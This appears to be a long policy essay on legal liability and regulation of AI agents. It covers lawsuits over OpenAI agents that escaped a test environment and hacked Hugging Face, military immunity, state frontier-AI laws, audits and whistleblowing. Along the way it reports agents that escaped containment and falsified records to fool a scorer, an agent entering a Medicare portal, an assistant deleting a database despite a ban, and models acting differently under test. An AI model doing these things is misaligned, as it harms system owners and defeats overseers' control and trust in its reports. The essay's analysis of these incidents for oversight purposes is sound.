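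It is hard to say whether LASST can sue, since it doesn't claim that any agent hacked it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private claimants must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The complaint describes this work as educating regulators, civil society and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

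California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members deal with an insurer's policy, and the court held that this was enough for it to sue, as long as the time wasn't spent on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can reply that a group devoted to safe technology was only doing its normal job when it explained the hack. Federal courts would probably be less receptive, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation can't give itself the right to sue by spending money on research and advocacy against something it opposes.

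*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, or causing such access, without authorisation. It would also forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The word "knowingly" could weaken the first part. If another swarm of agents escapes and no employee notices, OpenAI will argue that it didn't break the order. An injunction that required particular controls on testing would be easier to enforce.

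OpenAI calls the Hugging Face episode "a serious incident" but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". By late November, no ruling had been made public on whether LASST may sue or on its claims.

Four other groups, all nonprofits, went further on 12 November and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to freeze the development of the most advanced models (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They also use the Unfair Competition Law, and they quote the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, on the danger to humanity (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). A judge is much less likely to halt an industry than to order one company to fix its test environment.

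A lawsuit can help reveal what happened even if the claimant gets no money. In discovery, before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery in the state's case could produce a fuller account of what happened. If OpenAI objects to a request, a judge can overrule the objection. But Myrow notes that the public may learn little if the parties settle before trial.

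### Contracts that move the loss

Developers commonly use contracts to limit what they owe their business customers. Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 a year for its agent, and the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees. If a jury awards the injured patient $3 million against the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the model was the main cause of the injury. Some contracts also contain an indemnity, which requires the customer to reimburse the developer if someone sues the developer over the customer's use of the model.

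The patient never signed the contract, so it doesn't stop her from suing either party. But it determines who finally pays, and therefore who has a reason to make the agent safer. A large hospital chain might negotiate better terms, but a small clinic will usually have to accept the developer's, even though it knows far less about the model than the developer does.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would make such terms unenforceable if they waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability. It would also declare AI systems to be products, which would settle the argument about software.

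Under the bill, a claimant could win against a developer by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken all possible care. The bill defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't avoid liability on the ground that nobody had designed the agent to merge files wrongly. For a design claim, the patient would normally still have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable".

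The rules are much less strict for deployers than for developers. A deployer would be liable like a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the claim against a deployer that had done neither. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the claimant could collect from the deployer instead, which is a sensible protection when the developer is a start-up with no money.

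It also means the hospital would probably no longer be a defendant in the patient's federal case, because it used the agent as the developer intended, even though it chose to let the agent edit records and decided how closely to supervise it. The patient could try a negligence claim under state law, since the bill overrides only state laws that conflict with it, but the hospital would argue that the state's negligence law does conflict. A better rule would keep the deployer responsible for its own choice of tools.

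The bill might not help Hugging Face. It mentions harm to businesses, but it allows only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general to sue. The design rules also apply to the product "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI's research model had never been sold or distributed. Like the other pending bills, the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

### When the deployer is a military

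Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government in its own courts without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the United States consented to many claims over its employees' negligence, but Congress and the courts then made large exceptions.

| Doctrine | Leading case | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign immunity | *United States v. Sherwood* (1941) | No suit against the United States without its consent |
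| Combatant activities exception | *Koohi v. United States* (1992) | No claim over the military's combatant activities in time of war |
| Bar on service members' claims | *Feres v. United States* (1950) | No claim by service members for injuries connected with their service |
| Government contractor defence | *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) | Protects a supplier that followed the government's design |
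| State secrets privilege | *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) | Lets the government withhold evidence that could endanger national security |
| Political question doctrine | *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010) | Keeps courts out of decisions that belong to the president or Congress |

**A US resident** has the best chance. Suppose an AI agent running army logistics in Texas sends a fuel truck under a bridge that is too low, and the resulting fire burns a passing driver. The driver can claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the agent isn't an employee, so he needs to show that a person was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it. Showing that the agent was defective isn't enough. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about sonic booms from military aircraft, the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't allow liability without fault.

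The army will then argue that how much to test an agent is a policy choice, which the act also protects from lawsuits. This argument fails if an official broke a specific, mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed over a polio vaccine that an agency had allegedly licensed without receiving the required test data. The Pentagon's requirement that a person review AI-generated changes to safety-critical software might likewise support a claim if the army skipped the review, but a demand for "appropriate" human judgment probably wouldn't. Vague rules therefore protect the department in court as well as in an internal inquiry, which gives it a reason not to write clearer ones.

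A resident who suspects that a military agent has combined her travel, purchases and public posts into a profile may be unable to sue without evidence that it did. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not sue because they had not shown that the government had intercepted, or would certainly intercept, their communications. An agent that searches files the government already holds leaves people with even less evidence.

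**A soldier** has a much weaker claim. If the targeting agent labels an American patrol as a militia and the strike wounds a soldier, *Feres* blocks his suit against the United States, even if a commander was grossly careless. He gets medical care and disability benefits, but he can't sue to find out who approved the agent. A military can function with a narrower rule, as Britain's does. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let claimants proceed with a suit over a friendly-fire incident between tanks, which they blamed on a lack of equipment for recognising friendly vehicles.

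The soldier could sue the supplier instead. *Boyle* concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court set three conditions for protecting the manufacturer from liability: the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

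A developer that sells the army a general-purpose model would have trouble meeting the first condition, because no official specified how the model should choose between two conflicting database entries. The third condition gives developers a reason not to test for dangers, since a developer that never tests for a danger has nothing to disclose. The protection is also weak for a contractor that departed from its instructions. That was the issue in *Hencely v. Fluor*, a soldier's suit over a suicide bombing in Afghanistan, which reached the Supreme Court in 2025.

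The case might still fail for lack of evidence. In *Reynolds*, three widows asked for the Air Force's report on a bomber crash, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold it without showing it to the judge. When the report became public decades later, critics found that it contained evidence of poor maintenance but no details of the secret equipment on board. Logs from a targeting agent would contain sources and target data, so a claim of secrecy would be more believable, and a judge would find it harder to tell how much of the material was sensitive.

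**A foreign civilian** has almost no chance of winning in a US court. The closest precedent for the daughter of a nurse killed in the clinic strike is *Koohi*. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes*, which carried the computerised Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The families sued the United States and the companies behind Aegis. The appeals court dismissed both claims because, it reasoned, nobody owes a duty of care to people the military targets in combat, even if it targets them by mistake. The act separately excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

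A court could also refuse to review the strike. In *El-Shifa*, US missiles had destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link, but the appeals court wouldn't examine whether the attack was justified. Seven years after that ruling, the same court dismissed a suit over a drone strike in Yemen for similar reasons. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but asked in a separate opinion who would check such power if judges didn't.

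The daughter can't sue the captain personally either, because when a federal employee is sued over something done on the job, federal law makes the United States the defendant instead. A suit in an Iranian or other foreign court would face the immunity that states have in each other's courts. That leaves a voluntary payment. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military paid about $6,000 for each person killed, as condolence and without accepting legal liability. The families had no right to demand more.

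## Which rules can limit dangerous deployments before harm occurs?

Compensation can pay for a patient's intensive care, but it can't undo a death. Some harm is also larger than any company could pay for, and some victims, such as foreign civilians harmed in a US strike, have no realistic way to sue. Rules for these cases have to apply before the harm occurs, by limiting which models a company may release or what a deployer may connect them to.

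The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work better when companies know much more about their risks than a regulator does, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after an accident. Safety rules work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or might never be sued. Those conditions fit AI agents fairly well. A start-up's agent can do more damage than the start-up is worth, and Australia might never have discovered the break-in at its Medicare portal if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Developers do know more about their models than regulators do, but they can't predict exactly what an agent will do, so the gap in knowledge is probably smaller than in most industries.

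Rules also burden careful deployers, so they are hard to justify for mistakes that are easy to undo. The hospital can restore wrongly merged files if it keeps the originals and notices the error in time, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 has applied to the most powerful models since January 2026. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's rules on company disclosures and whistleblower protection take effect the same day, but its framework and audit rules do not apply until 2028, according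 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

New York's amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

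None of the three laws forbids a deployment or limits an agent's tools. The developer sets its own risk thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own plan. A detailed plan therefore gives a company more promises to break than a vague one.

Earlier drafts of these laws went further. The original RAISE bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState. The final act contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. California's lawmakers dropped a requirement in SB 53 for independent audits starting in 2030. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a bill that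 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### Would OpenAI have had to report its break-ins?

New York's act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
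- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused anything like $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. The agents escaped a closed environment and some of them falsified their records, but OpenAI could argue that the agents meant to fool an automated scorer, not its staff, or that the attack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare break-in fits the fourth kind even less well, since there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

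The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered both cases more clearly. Its definition of an incident, quoted in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls. The incident still had to give evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A simpler trigger would be any unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer, whatever the damage.

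New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives them 15 days. These periods start only when the company learns of the incident, so it can again benefit from not looking for incidents. New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Even a report filed on time might not help the victim, because it goes to a state office, is exempt from public-records requests, and doesn't have to be shared with the owner of the computer that the agent entered. New York will publish anonymised totals from 2028, which are useful for spotting trends, but Services Australia would have needed to be told directly.

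### What an auditor would check

Until recently, such laws relied on what developers reported about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to outside verification. From 2028, the law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. LegiScan's summary of the final bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), confirms the annual audits and the rules on access and publication.

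The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A legal right to documents would be a big improvement, since the researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had to accept the scope OpenAI set.

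But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which mostly requires the company to follow its own framework. Suppose an auditor had examined OpenAI's decision to restart its security tests in July. If the framework had a rule on restarts, the auditor could have found a breach. If it didn't, the auditor could have criticised OpenAI's internal controls, which the audit report must also assess, but couldn't have stopped the next test.

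California is setting rules for AI auditors before it requires any audits. Under GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the enacted text, a state agency must set up the procedure for designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028, but nobody has to hire one. A company sued over harm from its AI can tell the court that it passed an audit, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A second law creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early draft banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version mainly stops them from seeking a job with the client during the audit.

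The California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards yet, according to Citizen Portal. That is a fair complaint. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but no equally detailed rules cover how closely a company must watch its agents. However, SB 813 requires working groups, including engineers from competing companies, to help identify standards.

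A harder problem is that the company picks its auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the people who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could adopt these arrangements without changing what its auditors look for.

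### What the European Union regulates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates models and uses separately. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when more than 10^25 operations were used to train it, the developer must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall, which is a stronger preventive power than any of the three states has.

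The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and border control, come closest to governing a deployment. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

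The act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not by the tools they have. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can't change any files. The hospital's agent can edit every patient's file, but it might fall outside the high-risk rules because tidying records isn't a listed purpose.

The act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. It justifies this exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is better suited to regulating military operations. If the police later use an army's surveillance software, the act applies to that use. It would still not cover the agent that recommended the clinic as a target.

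| Law | Who it covers | Who checks | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | State emergency office; attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | A new office in the financial regulator; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Independent auditor; state emergency agency; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
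| EU rules for general-purpose models | All their developers; stricter duties for systemic risk | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Providers and deployers in listed fields | Mostly national authorities | Usually 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and the share shrinks as the company grows. The EU's fines are based on a percentage of revenue, so they can rise as the company grows.

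| Law | Does it govern the model? | Does it govern the deployment? | Does it reach tests and uses inside the company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Yes, through a framework and a report at release | No | Partly, through the framework and confidential risk summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, in the same way | No | Partly, with an outside audit from 2028 |
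| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | No | Mostly not before the model reaches the market |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Only as part of a system | Yes, once the duties apply | Yes for listed uses such as hiring; mostly not for tests before release |

No law in these tables currently specifies which tools an ordinary deployer may give an agent. The laws also don't cover military use, since the New York and Illinois definitions of catastrophic risk exclude "lawful activity of the federal government".

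### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to press accounts, they promised internal controls, internal and external auditors to assess safety, and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but says it raised the possibility of later regulation, although Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised an earlier order Trump signed on reviewing frontier models.

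Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The Associated Press article, published two months later, mentions no completed audit.

The accord covers roughly what the Illinois audits cover, but it has no fines or deadline. Still, if a signatory tells customers that outside auditors check its safety and then doesn't hire any, the FTC or a state attorney general could sue it for deception.

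### Limits on what an agent can touch

Other proposals limit what an agent can access. After the Hugging Face attack, Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to apply "least-privilege controls", giving an agent only the access its task requires. Software has to enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore a written ban, as Replit's assistant did when it deleted a database.

A regulator could combine such limits with minimum reliability scores and let permissions widen as an agent proves itself. For the hospital's agent, the stages might look like this:

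| Stage | What the agent may do | What it must show first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read files and suggest merges | Basic security and privacy checks |
| 2 | Merge files after a nurse approves | 300 correct suggestions in a row |
| 3 | Merge files alone, with an undo function | 3,000 correct merges in a row |
| 4 | Permanently delete records | A person approves every deletion, whatever the agent's record |

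The second stage would rule out error rates above about 1%, and the third above about 0.1%, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure. That is strict, because an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would get 3,000 merges right in a row only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000), so most agents that pass will be much better than the threshold. The third stage would also take 60 days at 50 duplicates a day. The hospital would have to start again when it changed the model, which gives it a reason to keep an older model that works.

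The trial also has to resemble the job. Merging 3,000 ordinary files doesn't show how the agent will handle the files of two patients who share a name and a birthday.

The fourth stage rations approval because reviewers have limited time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them irreversible, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking every action would take 333 hours of work a day, while checking only the irreversible ones would take a little over three. People who approve fewer actions may also look at each one more carefully than the captain with his 80 targets.

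It can be hard to decide which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file is, unless there is a backup. Reading private data is too, though less obviously, because a person or company that has seen the data can't unsee it. The agent in the Medicare case did most of its damage by reading. A good rule would also require approval before an agent uses a password it has found or enters a system that isn't part of its task.

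### Licences for agents and tools

A bill by Democratic Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would create something close to a licence. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that providers of shopping agents and similar services would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the special interfaces of large platforms. Providers would have to follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records in real time, and the FTC could remove those that didn't comply. In *AI AGENT Act*, Warner's office says it wants the agency to act quickly enough to "curtail products that violate consumers’ trust".

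This would stop a bad agent from causing further harm without a long trial. But Warner's bill is also meant to increase competition, so it requires platforms to give registered agents access. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that this access could give attackers more ways into a platform, and that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions.

The most dangerous tools should require a separate licence, whichever model uses them. Regulators could require a company to show how it would contain and stop an agent before letting the agent control part of a power grid, order synthetic DNA or test hacking techniques. Because the licence would apply to the tool, it would also cover open-weight models, whose use no developer monitors. Under such a licence, OpenAI might have had to convince an inspector that its test environment was secure again before restarting its agents in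 July.

It would be much harder to license common tools such as a web browser, which is all that some agents need to cause trouble.

### Aircraft, reactors and AI agents

Aviation and nuclear regulators already decide what may operate. According to Rabanser and colleagues, US aviation rules require flight-critical software to be deterministic (the same input always produces the same result), and the nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for reactors' computers. The nuclear regulator also licenses each plant and the people at its controls. A reactor needs these licenses as well as a good design before it can start, whereas the state AI laws concentrate on design.

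Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. An hour is a natural unit for a flight, but an agent might change one record in an hour or 10,000, so the same hourly failure rate could mean very different risks per change.

Engineers also reach such targets by combining parts that fail independently. If each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in 2% of cases and a second model checks its work. If the second model has a 90% chance of catching any mistake, mistakes get through in 0.2% of cases. If both models share a blind spot that causes half of the mistakes, the second model catches none of those and 90% of the rest, so mistakes get through in 1.1% of cases. The rate could be even higher if the two models are copies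 of the same model.

An agent's failure rate also depends on attackers. A web page can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into revealing data. Unlike bad weather, which doesn't adapt to an aircraft's weaknesses, attackers will keep looking for wording that works.

The practices of these industries transfer to AI better than their numbers do. Regulators approve a design for stated conditions and must approve significant changes, independent investigators study accidents, and authorities can ground every aircraft of one type. These safeguards can still fail. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before authorities grounded it worldwide in 2019.

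### Gaming, costs and lost benefits

Companies may learn to pass tests without making their products safer. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model might behave differently in a test even if nobody planned it, which is harder to detect because there may be no suspicious line of code. Inspectors could reduce the problem by examining random samples of logs from real use as well as test results. But Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

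Some industry groups opposed the Illinois audits, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary. The usual concern that regulation burdens small firms applies little to that law, because the audits cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and large developers also pay the state's costs of running the scheme. The concern applies more to limits on tools. A five-person company can build a dangerous agent on somebody else's model, so an exemption based on size would miss it, but requiring a licence for every tool would ruin it. It seems fairer to base the requirement on what the tool can do, so that a company whose agent only drafts emails for staff to send would need no licence.

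People can also die because a regulator is too cautious, for example if it holds back an agent that would have caught dangerous prescriptions. Staged permissions avoid much of this harm, because an agent can warn a pharmacist without being able to change the prescription. Requiring human approval works less well for an agent that defends a network, since an attack may be over in seconds. But blocking a connection is usually reversible, so the agent could block it immediately and a person could review the decision later.

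### Will Congress replace the state laws?

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them.

Supporters of a single national law say that different state rules burden companies, but lawyers disagree about how much the rules differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have effectively set a national standard. A developer can mostly satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty, such as the 72-hour deadline. California and Illinois rely on the same argument for uniformity when they bar their own cities from regulating frontier models.

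Illinois has also shown how a federal law could replace a state one without lowering the standard. Its agency can accept compliance with federal rules instead of state rules if the federal rules require equivalent incident reports and independent audits.

As of 4 December 2026, lawmakers hadn't agreed whether to override state laws or which safeguards to include in a federal law. The Associated Press lists national safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and a "kill switch" among the leading proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing before release but keep incident reports voluntary, although the 2026 break-ins exposed a gap most clearly in reporting.

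Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto their bills. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March proposals. Those proposals cover children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, subjects that have little to do with agents that break into computers.

A deal that gives companies one national rule and gives Democrats audits and incident reports looks more promising. Purser sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. The risk for the states is that Congress passes only the national rule, which could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

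## What can citizens do outside the courtroom?

Citizens can request government records, publish what they learn, protest and vote. All of this depends on information, because people can't object to an AI system they have never heard of.

### Asking the government for records

The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone, including a foreigner, request records from a federal agency without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer, though hard requests can take years. The act doesn't cover private companies, so nobody can use it to get OpenAI's logs.

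Three of the nine exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act matter most for military AI. They let agencies withhold classified information, confidential business information and internal advice. Suppose a reporter asks for records of the invented clinic strike. The army would probably withhold the agent's log as classified, the developer's test results as commercial secrets and its lawyers' memos as advice. It might release a general staffing order, which could show that the captain had 45 seconds per target. It could also refuse to confirm or deny that it used an AI agent.

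A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But the agency at fault usually decides what is secret, and judges rarely overrule it.

Persistent requests for government records sometimes succeed. The journalist Azmat Khan began requesting the US military's records on civilian casualties in 2017, and the New York Times sued for them. By December 2021 it had the military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, mostly from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The assessments described misidentified targets and poor intelligence, but none recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and the requests did not lead to sanctions for anyone.

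### What public registers leave out

Governments also publish registers of AI systems without waiting for a request. US civilian agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, but the Department of War and the intelligence agencies don't have to. The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems, but only authorities can read the entries on policing, migration and border control.

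Registers also tend to describe a system's purpose but not what it can access or change. Patients can't tell from an entry that reads "tidies patient records" whether the agent can delete a file. A line about the agent's tools would be easy to add and would often be the most useful part of the entry.

Military and intelligence uses of AI may become harder to track. In June 2026, President Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, in a memorandum that replaced a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

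Journalists and outside researchers provide some of the missing information. For example, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had compromised a Modal customer as well as Hugging Face (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the Minab case, satellite images showed the wall around the school, but only anonymous insiders could explain the outdated label.

### Who can speak up safely?

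In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter on the right to warn the public about AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks they feared weren't illegal yet.

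Protection depends on the employer, the subject and the person who receives the information.

| Who | Which disclosures count | To whom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff of large AI developers who handle serious safety risks (California's SB 53) | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State or federal authorities, or certain colleagues | A lawsuit for a court order, plus legal fees |
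| Staff of defence contractors | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority connected with a contract, or a substantial danger to the public | Congress, inspectors, auditors or certain managers | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| Members of the armed forces | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to the public | Congress, inspectors or the chain of command | An investigation and a corrected service record, but no lawsuit for damages |
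| Staff and contractors of AI companies (federal bill) | A security vulnerability, a breach of federal law or a failure to deal with a specific danger | Authorities, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

An OpenAI engineer who works on a Pentagon contract may already have whistleblower protection as a contractor's employee. A colleague who worries about an internal test often has less, since SB 53 covers only some staff and defines catastrophic risk narrowly. An alert like OpenAI's in June, about agents escaping a test environment, might not qualify for protection.

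The federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect that colleague better, because it would cover reports that a company failed to respond to a specific danger, even if the company broke no law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and will expire in January with the other bills.

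Even with such a law, an employee has to show that the company punished her for speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide it's safer to say nothing.

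None of the laws in the table lets a soldier or contractor give classified documents to a newspaper. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. An officer who thinks staff are approving AI-recommended targets too quickly can lawfully report it to an inspector general or Congress, but the public may never learn of the report.

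### When employees refuse the work

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, for which the company was building software to identify objects in drone footage. They wrote that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen employees resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

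Google left the project, but its promise about future work lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 it dropped both limits, and its executives argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models for classified work. Maven had continued with other suppliers, and US forces were using it when they struck the school in Minab. The employees changed what Google did for several years but didn't stop the military from getting the software.

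The employees' influence came from being hard to replace, and it has limits. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* had a harder target, the speed of AI development, which no single company sets. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in August, but only after break-ins by their own agents, so the pauses are weak evidence that the letter worked. Both companies' chief executives signed a White House accord in September, but most of what it promises has yet to happen.

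### What polls and votes can show

In September 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI has been developing "too fast". With a typical sample of about 1,000 people, the margin of error would be three or four percentage points, so the majority isn't in doubt. But opinions about speed are weak evidence of which military uses people would forbid.

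The advocacy group's poll is closer to the subject. It found that 75% wanted meaningful human judgment over lethal force, but hardly anyone objects to "meaningful" judgment. A more informative question would include a trade-off, such as whether an officer should approve every drone attack even if that meant jamming could disable the drones.

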